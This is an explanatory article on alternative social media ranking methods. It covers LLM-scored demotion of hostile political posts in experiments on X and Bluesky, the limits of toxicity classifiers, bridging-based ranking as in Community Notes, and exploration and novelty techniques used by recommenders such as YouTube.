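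### Turning a political science survey into a ranking rule

Toxicity scores measure how people talk, so they can miss what is harmful about a political post. A polite post arguing that the writer's party should ignore an election it loses would get a much lower toxicity score than an obscene rant about a referee.

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) built a classifier for the political problem. An objective function is whatever an algorithm tries to maximise or minimise, and they call it *societal* when it is made from a concept that social scientists have already defined and measured. Such concepts come with survey questions and instructions for human coders that are precise enough to turn into instructions for a language model.

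They started with eight attitudes from a large study of threats to American democracy:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for candidates who ignore democratic rules
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have contact with the other side
- rejection of facts that favour the other side

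In the first of three studies, people rated political posts for these attitudes by hand. The researchers then showed 1,380 Democrats and Republicans different versions of a prepared feed. Compared with an engagement-based version, moving the worst posts down reduced animosity towards the other party by 0.25 SD, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20 SD. Participants didn't rate their experience any worse or engage less.

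GPT-4 replaced the human coders in the second study, and its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with theirs. In the third, 558 people used feeds ranked with the model's scores, and demotion again reduced animosity by 0.25 SD. These are fairly large effects for a change in the order of posts, but participants read a prepared political feed, and most people's own feeds contain much less politics.

### Ten days on X

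Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues tried the method on people's real feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

The researchers did this without X's help, using a browser extension. When a participant opened the For You feed on a computer, the extension intercepted the posts in batches of about 35 and sent their text to the researchers' server. A small model picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5 then checked each of these for the eight attitudes, and a post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. The first load took about three seconds longer than usual, including in the control groups.

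There were two experiments side by side. In one, the extension moved every hostile post down by this many places:

places moved = position × number of attitudes × 10

A post in third place that expressed four of the attitudes would drop by 120 places. Half of the participants viewed fewer than about 94 posts a day, so many would never have scrolled that far. In the other experiment, the extension inserted hostile posts near the top, using ones that X had recommended to other participants of the same party in the previous 24 hours. Each experiment had a control group whose feed kept its original order.

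In July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, the researchers used two survey companies to recruit Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5% political. They left the feeds unchanged for three days, then reordered them for seven. A total of 1,256 people finished, 727 in the experiment that reduced hostile posts and 529 in the one that added them. About two thirds were Democrats.

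Before the reordering began, hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. Demotion cut this exposure by 91%, and insertion raised it by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), in a survey the day after the experiment and in occasional questions in the feed. In the feed, they also rated their emotions from 0 to 100. The table gives the difference from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

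| Measure (0–100) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

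Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt, and the researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift of about two points with three years of growth in partisan hostility in the United States. This comparison makes a small shift sound large, and the confidence intervals range from almost no effect to about twice the estimate. But the two experiments moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions, which would be unlikely if the effect weren't real.

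Adding 23% had about as much effect as taking away 91%, probably because the extension chose the added posts from the 100 most hostile available and put them where people would see them.

Answers to the questions in the feed probably overstate the lasting effect. The questions appeared where a hostile post had been or would have been, so people in the first control group often answered just after reading one. By the next day, the differences in emotion were no longer significant. The difference in warmth remained, but the researchers didn't survey people again to see how long it lasted.

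Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. About 74% said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X, and the rest mostly guessed at changes that hadn't happened.

Moving people to a chronological feed during the 2020 election had no detectable effect on polarization. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that this is compatible with the X study's results because changing how much animosity people see has a measurable effect, while changing which side's posts they see often has little. A chronological feed also changes many things at once, and some of the changes could cancel out. Daniel Gayo Avello, another computer scientist quoted there, notes that the X study's participants may not be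 typical, since they had agreed to install an extension and used X in a browser instead of the app.

### Did people use X less?

The preprint reports no significant effect on engagement. These are the averages for each control group and the matching treatment group.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts: control → treated | More hostile posts: control → treated |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 1.53 → 1.49 | 1.65 → 1.53 |
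| Posts liked, as a share of those viewed | 4.96% → 4.15% | 4.48% → 5.46% |
| Posts reposted, as a share of those viewed | 0.74% → 0.46% | 0.52% → 1.07% |

These numbers don't rule out a drop in engagement. Reposting was more than a third lower when people saw fewer hostile posts and about twice as high when they saw more. The researchers chose the sample size to detect changes on the thermometer, and engagement varies so much between people that the study could easily have missed a difference that a platform would care about.

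The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in the published version of the study, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. This may be compatible with the preprint's figures for likes, since someone who views fewer posts will usually like fewer of them even if the share they like stays the same. But it weakens the case that a platform loses nothing by demoting hostile posts.

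### Demoting accounts instead of posts

A small number of accounts write a disproportionate share of toxic posts, so a feed could also limit how often those accounts appear. Researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago tested such a feed on Bluesky, and *Nature* published the results in May 2026. They randomly assigned 2,000 users to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or one they had designed for eight weeks around the 2024 election.

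According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), the engagement-based feed had about 37% more political and morally outraged content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The redesigned feed had less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based one. After the election, people using the redesigned feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

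It isn't clear what produced these results. According to the university's press release, the new feed demotes "super-posters", shows fewer toxic posts and shows more constructive ones. According to Kellogg Insight, the business school's magazine, the feed only makes the most extreme users less visible and makes no decisions about content. If the press release is right, the experiment can't separate the benefit of demoting super-posters from that of demoting toxic posts.

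Demoting accounts could avoid some of the problems of judging individual posts. For example, a feed can limit prolific accounts without having to detect sarcasm. But it may bury a harmless post because of who wrote it, and a person who posts often about a local emergency could lose reach just when others need the information.

### What the classifiers get wrong

Perspective scores a short text without information about who is speaking, who they are speaking to or what came before, so two friends teasing each other get the same score as two strangers fighting with the same words. An annotator who doesn't know a dialect may mistake a friendly phrase in it for an insult, and a model trained on that label will repeat the mistake.

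Some of its failures affect the people that moderation should protect. Jigsaw reported that in its own early tests, sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic just because they named an identity. Hartmann and colleagues also cite studies in which classifiers treated reclaimed slurs as abuse and labelled posts that argued against hate as hateful. Since Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, outsiders can measure such biases but can't trace their source.

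Other posts get scores that are too low. Hate that relies on hints or background knowledge often goes undetected, and sarcasm is also hard to detect because the words may be polite. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation, so a long post that turned nasty near the end could get a low score.

Researchers tested Perspective on tweets by members of the US Congress that human coders had marked as civil or uncivil. They used F1, a score that summarises how well a classifier finds the right items without flagging the wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Perspective scored at most 0.33 at every cutoff they tried. A classifier would get that score if it found a third of the uncivil tweets and only a third of its flags were correct. A fair objection is that Perspective's makers designed it to detect toxicity, not political incivility.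 It has also done better than academic models at finding hate speech in realistic tests, although all of them did badly.

The scores can also change without warning. When researchers rescored an old set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, cutting the number labelled toxic by 49%. After such an update, a platform with a fixed cutoff could hide far fewer posts even if the posts and its settings stayed the same.

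Language models can use more of a post's context. In the experiment on X, GPT-3.5 also received the text of any quoted post and the title and description of any linked article. Piccardi and colleagues write that the method matches human judgments about as well as trained annotators match one another, but a platform can't work out from that average how often it would wrongly push a post down. Their system also read only text, so it would have missed an insult inside an image or a video.

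These errors are a good reason to penalize posts modestly rather than hide them. If the classifier misread the caption on the friend's photo as toxic and gave it a score of 0.30, a penalty weight of 0.2 would lower the photo's ranking score by 0.06, to 0.29. The insult, at 0.33, would move back into first place, but the photo would stay in the feed, whereas a toxicity cutoff of 0.25 would hide it.

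### Who decides what counts as hostile?

Even a classifier that made no mistakes would need a definition of toxicity, and people disagree about what that definition should include. Anger is sometimes reasonable. A post that accuses a politician of trying to overturn an election may express dislike, distrust and opposition to working with the other party because of something the politician really did. Demoting the post would protect the reader's feelings towards that party, but it might keep the reader from learning why others are angry.

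The definition can also affect the two parties unequally. In the feeds Piccardi and colleagues collected before they changed anything, GPT-3.5 classified 34% of the political posts shown to Republicans as hostile, compared with 29% of those shown to Democrats. The gap could reflect a real difference in the posts, a bias in the classifier or a choice of attitudes that fits one side better. Whichever explanation is right, a platform using the same rule would demote a larger share of political posts in Republicans' feeds, and some users would see this as censorship.

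Jia told Northeastern Global News (*New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*) that such concerns were part of the reason the team removed no posts. Anyone who kept scrolling could still see them all. This answer works better for a mild demotion than for the one in the experiment, which cut exposure by 91% and so, for most readers, wasn't very different from removal.

In their earlier study, Jia and colleagues found that participants didn't see demotion or removal as a threat to free speech. But people have little reason to object to a demotion they can't see, and the people who wrote the demoted posts might have answered differently.

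Their more convincing reply is that every feed already has values built in, if only through the weights on likes and replies. A written list of eight attitudes at least lets people see and debate the choice. Jia and colleagues suggest that the public could help choose the values. A platform could also let users set the strength of the penalty, as MySky does with its slider for constructiveness.

### Perspective is about to close

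Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February and won't directly help users move to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity service has fallen.

MySky's developers may have to find a substitute for the Perspective classifiers used in their constructiveness score. Researchers will no longer be able to rerun old studies to check their Perspective scores. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so developers can compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts.

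Large language models are the obvious replacement despite their cost. The work on X suggests they can apply definitions more specific than "toxic". But unless a platform runs its own model, it would still depend on a company that can change or withdraw the model.

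## Can a feed favour posts that opposing groups both approve of?

A toxicity score depends only on the words of a post, but a platform can also look at who liked it. If people who usually disagree with each other like the same post, it probably does more than argue for one side. Researchers call ranking that favours such posts bridging-based ranking. It still uses engagement signals, but likes from one group alone are not enough to put a post at the top.

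*Bridging-Based Ranking*, a policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center, bases its case on incentives. People can turn attention into money and power, so a feed that gives attention to divisive behaviour rewards it.

### Equal approval, unequal scores

Suppose the invented feed has as many left-wing users as right-wing ones. Among the people who see post A, the insulting political post, 80% of left-wing users and no right-wing users like it. In each group, 40% like post D, the polite explanation of a tax vote.

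| Post | Left | Right | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: insulting political post | 80% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0 |
| D: polite political post | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.16 |

The posts tie on average approval, but D comes first by a wide margin when they are ranked by minimum approval, the approval rate in the group that likes the post least. A's minimum would still be zero even if every left-wing user liked it.

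Two platforms where people vote on short policy statements already use such formulas. Remesh takes the lowest approval rate across groups that are usually chosen in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote and multiplies the groups' approval rates.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) show in *The Structure of Bridging* that the two formulas can disagree. Suppose one group has 70 people, the other has 30, and 60 people in total approve of a statement. The lower of the two groups' approval rates is highest when 60% of each group approves, and multiplying the rates then gives 0.36. But the product rises to 0.43 if 30 people from each group approve, which is everyone in the small group and 43% of the large one. A platform therefore has to decide whether balanced support means equal shares of each group or equal numbers of people from each.

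### How Community Notes finds agreement

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. Roughly speaking, X shows a note to everyone only if people on both sides of the political spectrum rate it as helpful. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, explain that the system estimates each note's slant from the pattern of ratings. The basic model is:

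predicted rating = overall level + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The overall level is how favourable ratings are in general, and the rater term is how generous this particular person is. Viewpoints are positions on a line, negative on one side and positive on the other. Multiplying the rater's viewpoint by the note's raises the predicted rating if they are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. A computer adjusts these numbers until the predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible. The note term is the approval that remains after accounting for generosity and shared viewpoints.

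Suppose the overall level is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right.

| Note | Left | Right | Note term | Note viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases only the left | 100% | 0% | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Pleases most people | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | 0 |

Unanimous support from one side produces a note term of only 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.4, a note would also need some support from the other side to pass, so a high note term indicates agreement between the two sides.

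The model also corrects for an unbalanced group of raters. If 90 out of 100 raters were on the left, the first note would have 90% approval overall and the second 80%, but their note terms would stay the same.

A middling note term is less informative. Posts A and D would both get 0.2, because the note term here depends on the average of the two sides. They would differ only in their viewpoints, −0.4 for A and 0 for D. A feed that sorted posts by the note term alone would therefore rank them equally, as the simple average did. The method works better for deciding which notes score above a high threshold than for ordering everything below it.

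Some evidence links approval from both sides to higher quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Twitter's researchers, who found that the notes this method favoured were rated as more helpful and did better at correcting false information. They also cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, in which comments that engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. Neither finding shows that reading such posts changes how people feel about their opponents.

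### Looking for constructive words instead

A new post has no likes from either side, so a platform has to wait for reactions or predict them before it can calculate a bridging score. It also has to work out who usually disagrees with whom. A classifier that looks for traits such as curiosity or compassion needs neither reactions nor this information, so it can score a post as soon as someone publishes it. MySky's constructiveness score works this way.

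A classifier measures how a post is written, which may have little to do with who approves of it. It could give a high score to a compassionate, carefully reasoned case for stricter abortion laws that pleases only one side, and a low score to a blunt joke about airline delays that pleases nearly everyone. A six-month trial in 2024 tested two rankings based on these ideas, Diverse Approval and Uprank Bridging.

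The Knight-Georgetown Institute also uses the word "bridging" for two other designs. Sparkable, a non-profit social network, favours posts that get high ratings from users who have disagreed before. The video site Dailymotion announced a feed that adds videos with strong or different opinions on topics the user already enjoys, but the feed doesn't require opposing groups to approve of those videos.

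### The Bluesky experiment

The Bluesky feed that demotes super-posters, which William Brady and colleagues call "diversified extremity", is closer to the classifier approach. Its ranking also depends on how toxic or constructive a post is, but not on whether both parties approve of it.

The researchers compared this feed with an engagement-based one and a chronological one, and surveyed the 2,000 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, every week. They were especially interested in posts about political groups, morality or strong emotions. The comparison below comes from a third-party summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

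| Comparison | Type of content | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement-based vs chronological, before the election | Group, moral and emotional | +5.1% |
| Engagement-based vs chronological, after the election | Group, moral and emotional | +23.1% |
| Engagement-based vs chronological | Toxic | +13% to +17% |
| Diversified extremity vs engagement-based | Group, moral and emotional | −6% to −7% |

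After the election, people on the engagement-based feed perceived more dislike between the two parties than people on the chronological feed did. The redesigned feed had no significant effect on this perception. The engagement-based feed also made people worse at judging how acceptable others find toxic political posts, while the redesigned feed helped them judge this. The summary and Northwestern University give conflicting accounts of whether people on the engagement-based feed overestimated or underestimated others' tolerance of such posts.

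After the election, people enjoyed Bluesky more with the redesigned feed than with the engagement-based one, partly because the engagement-based feed made Bluesky less enjoyable, according to the summary. People rated the posts in the redesigned feed as slightly less enjoyable, so they may have liked the platform better without finding each post more entertaining.

The engagement-based feed didn't significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, so most had no such behaviour to reduce. Bluesky's users also lean left, which limits how far the results apply elsewhere. This would also make a true bridging feed hard to run there, because few conservatives would be available to approve posts.

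### Three posts and a change of mind

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) tested ranking by approval from both sides more directly in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*. They published a longer version in April 2026 with the same main conclusions. The figures here come from the first version.

In the first stage, 497 Americans voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions that would soon prove true or false, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

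In the second stage, 995 other people stated their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, read three arguments on each topic and stated their beliefs again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five feeds:

- **Random:** any three arguments.
- **Engagement-based:** the arguments with the most votes, whether up or down.
- **Personalised engagement-based:** the arguments with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
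- **Bridging-based:** the arguments with the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes.
- **Intelligence-based:** arguments that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side tended to pass over, in the hope of showing people inconvenient facts.

Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each feed. They measured whether opinions within a group moved closer together and whether the group's average prediction became more accurate. The table shows how often a group from the first feed did better than one from the comparison feed, where 50% means no difference.

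| Comparison feed | Bridging-based: more agreement | Intelligence-based: more accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement-based | 65% | 60% |
| Engagement-based | 38% | 17% |
| Random | 35% | 67% |
| Bridging-based | – | 57% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – |

The bridging feed produced more agreement than the feed most like those on current platforms, but less agreement than three randomly chosen arguments did. Burton and colleagues call this partial support because they had decided in advance that beating any one of the other feeds would count.

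In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, Burton says that the intelligence-based feed improved accuracy compared with both random and engagement-based ranking. It did do better than the personalised engagement-based feed, but the non-personalised engagement-based feed did much better on accuracy than the intelligence-based one.

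The rule for choosing bridging posts may explain some of the disappointing result. It favours posts with an even ratio of approval between the two sides, however few people approve. A post liked by 5% of each side would tie with D and beat a post liked by 60% of one side and 50% of the other. Ranking by the lower of the two sides' approval rates would put the 60%/50% post first.

The experiment was also small for the number of comparisons. Each feed had about 200 readers, so the groups of 100 overlapped heavily. The percentages come without margins of error, and results varied a lot between topics.

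Participants rated the personalised engagement-based feed most insightful and gave it the most upvotes, although it did worst on agreement and accuracy. They found the bridging feed more insightful than the plain engagement-based one. Lorenz-Spreen acknowledges in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) that a better algorithm has little value if users leave the platform.

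### Would everything become bland?

Vague statements might do well under bridging, because each side can read its own meaning into them. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, using four Polis discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Language models played people with different viewpoints and judged what each statement would allow in particular cases. A statement counted as more ambiguous the more these simulated readers disagreed.

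Ambiguity was not significantly associated with the minimum approval across groups in any of the four discussions. In a separate British experiment, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" answers and more lukewarm ones, but they hardly won over opponents. These results are reassuring, although the simulated readers' scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with those of real people in the one test that compared them.

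A post can also be bland without being vague. A kitten video that 70% of each side likes would outrank the explanation of the tax vote under any of these formulas. A platform could prevent this by using the bridging score only to compare political posts with one another, so that D would compete with A but not with the kitten video.

### Would minority grievances sink?

Suppose a post describes police abuse of a minority, and 90% of that minority but only 10% of the majority approve of it. Its lower approval rate is 10%, so it would rank below almost anything that both groups mildly like. But the post may be accurate and important, and the majority may need to see it precisely because they don't want to.

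The minimum gives minorities some protection, since a post they hate can't rise on the majority's support. But it also lets a small group of extremists block posts. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) acknowledges that the least agreeable group completely determines the minimum, whatever its size. It proposes a softer formula in which the other groups' approval also counts and larger groups can have more influence. This would weaken the extremists' veto but could also weaken the protection for minorities.

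A platform could instead make bridging one term in the ranking score, so that a post with strong support from one group could still reach many people. To check whether the ranking achieves its purpose, the platform could track signs of how groups treat each other, such as the weekly number of dehumanising remarks per user, as Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023) suggests. A post about police abuse might improve relations in the long run even if it gets little approval from the majority.

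### Which division should a feed bridge?

A post that unites left and right may still divide renters from homeowners, or young people from old. Polis and Remesh each divide people into groups in only one way, so they can miss other divisions. Blair and colleagues propose using many divisions. To score a statement, their method goes through every other statement, splits people into those who approve of that other statement and those who don't, checks how well the statement being scored is received in both groups, and averages the results.

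Suppose four out of six people approve of statement X, and two approve of statement Y. One of Y's two supporters and three of its four opponents approve of X, so X's approval rates in the two groups are 50% and 75%. Its minimum for this division is 50%. The method repeats this calculation for every other statement.

In tests on votes from Polis and a French presidential election, the new measures were more robust than Polis's method when many votes were missing. This matters for a feed because most people never see most posts. But averaging gives every statement equal weight, so twenty statements about parking would count for twenty times as much as one about abortion, and someone still has to decide which disagreements are important.

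### Could coordinated accounts fake agreement?

Buying likes from one's own side wouldn't help under the minimum, so an attacker would need accounts that appear to belong to the other side. If 1,000 right-wing users had seen post A and none liked it, about 667 convincing fake accounts could raise its right-wing approval to 40%. If only 30 had seen it, 20 would be enough. Attackers could also use such accounts to lower a post's rank by withholding approval.

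To look convincing, fake accounts would first have to like many posts that the other side likes, which takes time and helps the attackers' opponents. A platform could make this harder by counting only accounts with a long record, or by waiting until enough people on each side have reacted. Both defences would slow the spread of new posts and reduce the influence of new users. Community Notes has an easier task than a feed, because its raters have to enrol and it can wait before showing a note. Neither Brady's experiment nor Burton's included organised attackers, so they don't show how well these defences would work.

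## How does a recommender surface what a person has not explored, and how much novelty do people want?

Demoting insults and favouring posts that both sides like can change which political posts reach the top of a feed, but neither does much to raise the woodworking video's ranking. The video ranks low because the user has never opened anything on the topic, and as long as it does, the system can't learn whether the user would like it.

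To break this loop, a platform has to show some items whose value to the user is uncertain, which researchers call exploration. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) distinguish user exploration, which introduces a person to unfamiliar content, from item exploration, which gives new or little-seen content a chance to find an audience. One can happen without the other. For example, recommending a new video about someone's favourite football club helps its creator but doesn't widen the viewer's interests.

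### New, rare, varied or surprising

In interviews for *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), people treated novelty and diversity as a single quality, "something different". Researchers measure several separate things.

Novelty to the user is how unfamiliar an item is to one particular person. Rarity depends on everybody else. Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues (2008), in *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems*, measured it in bits:

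rarity = −log₂(share of users who have seen the item)

On a popularity-based measure of novelty, an item that half of all users have seen scores 1 bit, and one that 1 in 1,000 have seen scores about 10. On a platform with a million users, a friend's photo that 50 people have seen scores about 14 bits, but it isn't novel to someone who sees that friend's photos every week. A famous film can score under 2 bits and still be new to a person who has never heard of it.

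Diversity within a list is how much its items differ from one another. Ten woodworking videos in a row would be novel to the user in the example but not diverse. *Recommender Systems* (2012), a review, distinguishes this from diversity between users, which is high when different people get different lists. A platform that gave each person a narrow list on a different topic would have high diversity between users but low diversity within each list.

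Serendipity is harder to measure because it depends on how the person reacts. Researchers usually define a serendipitous item as one that is relevant, unexpected and novel. But in *What Is Serendipity?*, Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025) point out that studies often measure relevance as similarity to what a person already likes and novelty as difference from it, so an item has to be both similar and different. They interviewed 17 people in Belgium about discoveries on services such as Spotify, YouTube and Instagram. The discoveries that felt serendipitous were fortuitous, refreshing and enriching, and the researchers call the opposite of enriching "brainrot".

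A refreshing item didn't have to be new, because people also enjoyed reconnecting with an old taste. Similarly, in *RecField* (2026), a user study of film recommendations, people who got recommendations gave their favourite films higher ratings for broadening their preferences, but not for being unexpected or previously unknown to them. The recommendations seem to have led people to reconsider films they already knew or films close to their tastes.

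Rarity alone is a poor guide to what people will value. Using data from Delicious, a site where people saved web links, Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues tested a method that favours obscure links. On average, only 2.2 people had saved each of the method's top 20 recommendations, compared with 346 for a method that favours popular links. Blending the two methods improved both accuracy and diversity.

### Adding a bonus for novelty

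The simplest way to favour unfamiliar items is to add a novelty term to the ranking score. Suppose that, for this user, novelty is 0.1 for the insulting political post, 0 for the friend's photo and 0.9 for the woodworking video.

| Post | Original score | Plus 0.3 × novelty | Plus 0.5 × novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: insulting political post | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| B: friend's photo | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
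| C: woodworking video | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

With a weight of 0.3, the video passes the photo, but the insult still ranks first. The video ranks first only if the weight is above 0.425, and the insult then ranks second. Novelty alone doesn't remove toxic posts, and here it slightly helps one. The insult comes from a stranger and the photo from a friend, so the insult's lead over the photo grows from 0.10 to 0.13.

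This kind of bonus also rewards every unfamiliar topic equally, including those the user would hate. Platforms therefore use more selective methods.

### Why the most accurate list can be too narrow

Platforms often treat accuracy and diversity as competing goals. In *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) argue that the two goals seem to conflict because the usual accuracy measures don't account for how few of the recommended items a person will consume.

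Suppose someone has time for one video, with a 60% chance of wanting cooking and a 40% chance of wanting woodworking. On average, 60% of the videos on a page with two cooking videos match what they want, compared with 50% on a page with one of each. But the mixed page always has a video of the kind they want, while the cooking page has none 40% of the time.

A common way to build a more varied page is maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998. It is a form of reranking that fills one place at a time with the item that has the highest value of:

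λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already picked

The number λ is between 0 and 1, and a lower value gives more variety. Suppose the invented feed also contains a second insulting post, with a score of 0.43 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and the other posts have nothing in common. With λ at 0.7, the first insult takes the top place, and the remaining posts have these values:

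| Candidate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Second insult | 0.7 × 0.43 − 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Friend's photo | 0.7 × 0.35 − 0.3 × 0 | 0.25 |
| Woodworking video | 0.7 × 0.11 − 0.3 × 0 | 0.08 |

The photo goes second, the woodworking video third and the second insult last. With λ at 0.8, the second insult would rank above the video. The method can't change which post comes first, because there are no earlier posts to compare it with. It also doesn't measure what is new to the user, so it could produce a varied list of things they have already seen many times.

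### Guessing whether someone wants to explore

YouTube tested a method that adjusts the mix of familiar and unfamiliar channels to the person and the moment. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, trained a model to estimate whether someone opening the landing page wants a video from an unfamiliar channel or from one they have seen before. Rather than ask users, the team counted anyone in the training data who watched an unfamiliar channel as having wanted to explore.

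The model's predictions suggest that people are more likely to explore later in a session, perhaps after catching up on their usual channels. A person's predicted interest in exploring varies a lot within a day, but its daily average is fairly stable.

The method then fills the page one place at a time, using:

score = usual ranking score × (chance that the video suits what the user wants now)^γ

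After each pick, it assumes that the user has rejected the video and updates its guess about what the user wants. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone wants a familiar channel and a 40% chance that they want a new one, and a video of the right kind satisfies them half the time. YouTube puts a familiar channel first. If the user rejects it, either they wanted a familiar channel but not this video (30%) or they wanted a new one (40%). The chance that they want a new channel is now 40 ÷ 70, or 57%, so a new channel becomes a stronger candidate for second place. (This example applies Bayes' rule directly, because the paper's printed update rule changes nothing when combined with its own earlier simplification.)

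The exponent γ controls the strength of the effect. YouTube used 0.02, so a video that is twice as likely as another to suit what the user wants gains only 1.4% in score relative to it. This can reorder videos whose scores are nearly equal, but it would leave the woodworking video in last place.

In the live test, overall enjoyment rose by 0.09% and daily active users by 0.05%, or one extra user for every 2,000. The comparison feed already had boosts for diversity and novelty, so these are gains on top of earlier methods. "Enjoyment" is YouTube's own measure, which combines time spent, survey answers and checks on content quality in undisclosed proportions. YouTube described the test as long term but didn't disclose its length. People watched more videos from unfamiliar channels and were more likely to go back to those channels later, which suggests they weren't just clicking out of curiosity.

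### Giving unproven videos a chance

A new video has no record, so its predicted engagement may be badly wrong. One solution is to add a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated value + c × uncertainty

The uncertainty shrinks as more people see the video. Suppose a platform assumes that a new video satisfies 10% of viewers and gives this assumption as much weight as ten real viewings. The table tracks a video that does satisfy 10% of its viewers, with *c* set to 2.

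| Times shown | Estimated value | Uncertainty (SD) | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.23 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.16 |
| 990 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.12 |

The platform ranks the video high while it has little data on it, then ranks it by its record. If the video satisfied fewer people, its estimated value would fall too.

Su and colleagues tested a variant on a short-video platform with billions of users. Their system predicts whether a viewer will finish a video, then replaces the prediction with a random draw from a bell curve around it. The width of the curve depends on:

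variance = σ² × φᵀΣ⁻¹φ

Here φ is a list of numbers describing the user and the video together, Σ adds up the descriptions of the pairs the system has already learned from, and σ² sets the overall amount of randomness. If the system has learned from many similar pairs, the curve is narrow and the draw stays close to the prediction. For an unusual pair, the curve is wide, so the video sometimes gets a high score by chance and the system learns from the result.

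In a six-week test, positive interactions with videos less than an hour old rose by 1.49%. The number of topics each user interacted with positively rose by 1.25%, and the number of satisfied daily users increased. This method can widen people's interests as well as help new videos, although it still ranks videos by how likely people are to finish watching them.

The same kind of estimate can also help a platform avoid showing a new video to the wrong people. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter at YouTube that withholds a new video from a viewer if:

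predicted satisfaction of this viewer < the video's average satisfaction − 2 × its uncertainty

For the video in the table, the filter would exclude no viewers at first. After 90 showings, it would exclude viewers whose predicted satisfaction was below 0.04, and after 990 showings, those below 0.08. In a live test, the platform showed exploratory videos 20% less often, but the stock of videos it could recommend grew by 10%. Satisfaction measures rose by 40% to 50%.

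### Does a larger choice keep people coming back?

Exploration often looks neutral or harmful in an ordinary A/B test, according to Su and colleagues. People see more poor videos, while the benefits take months to appear. When exploration discovers a good video, the comparison group can watch it too, which hides part of the benefit.

The researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users could see only 5% of the videos. One group got the usual ranking, while the other had places reserved for new and little-seen videos, chosen for their similarity to what each user had watched. A video stopped qualifying for these places once it had received a set number of positive interactions, and the researchers counted only later interactions.

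| Positive interactions needed | Time allowed | Change in number of videos reaching this level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
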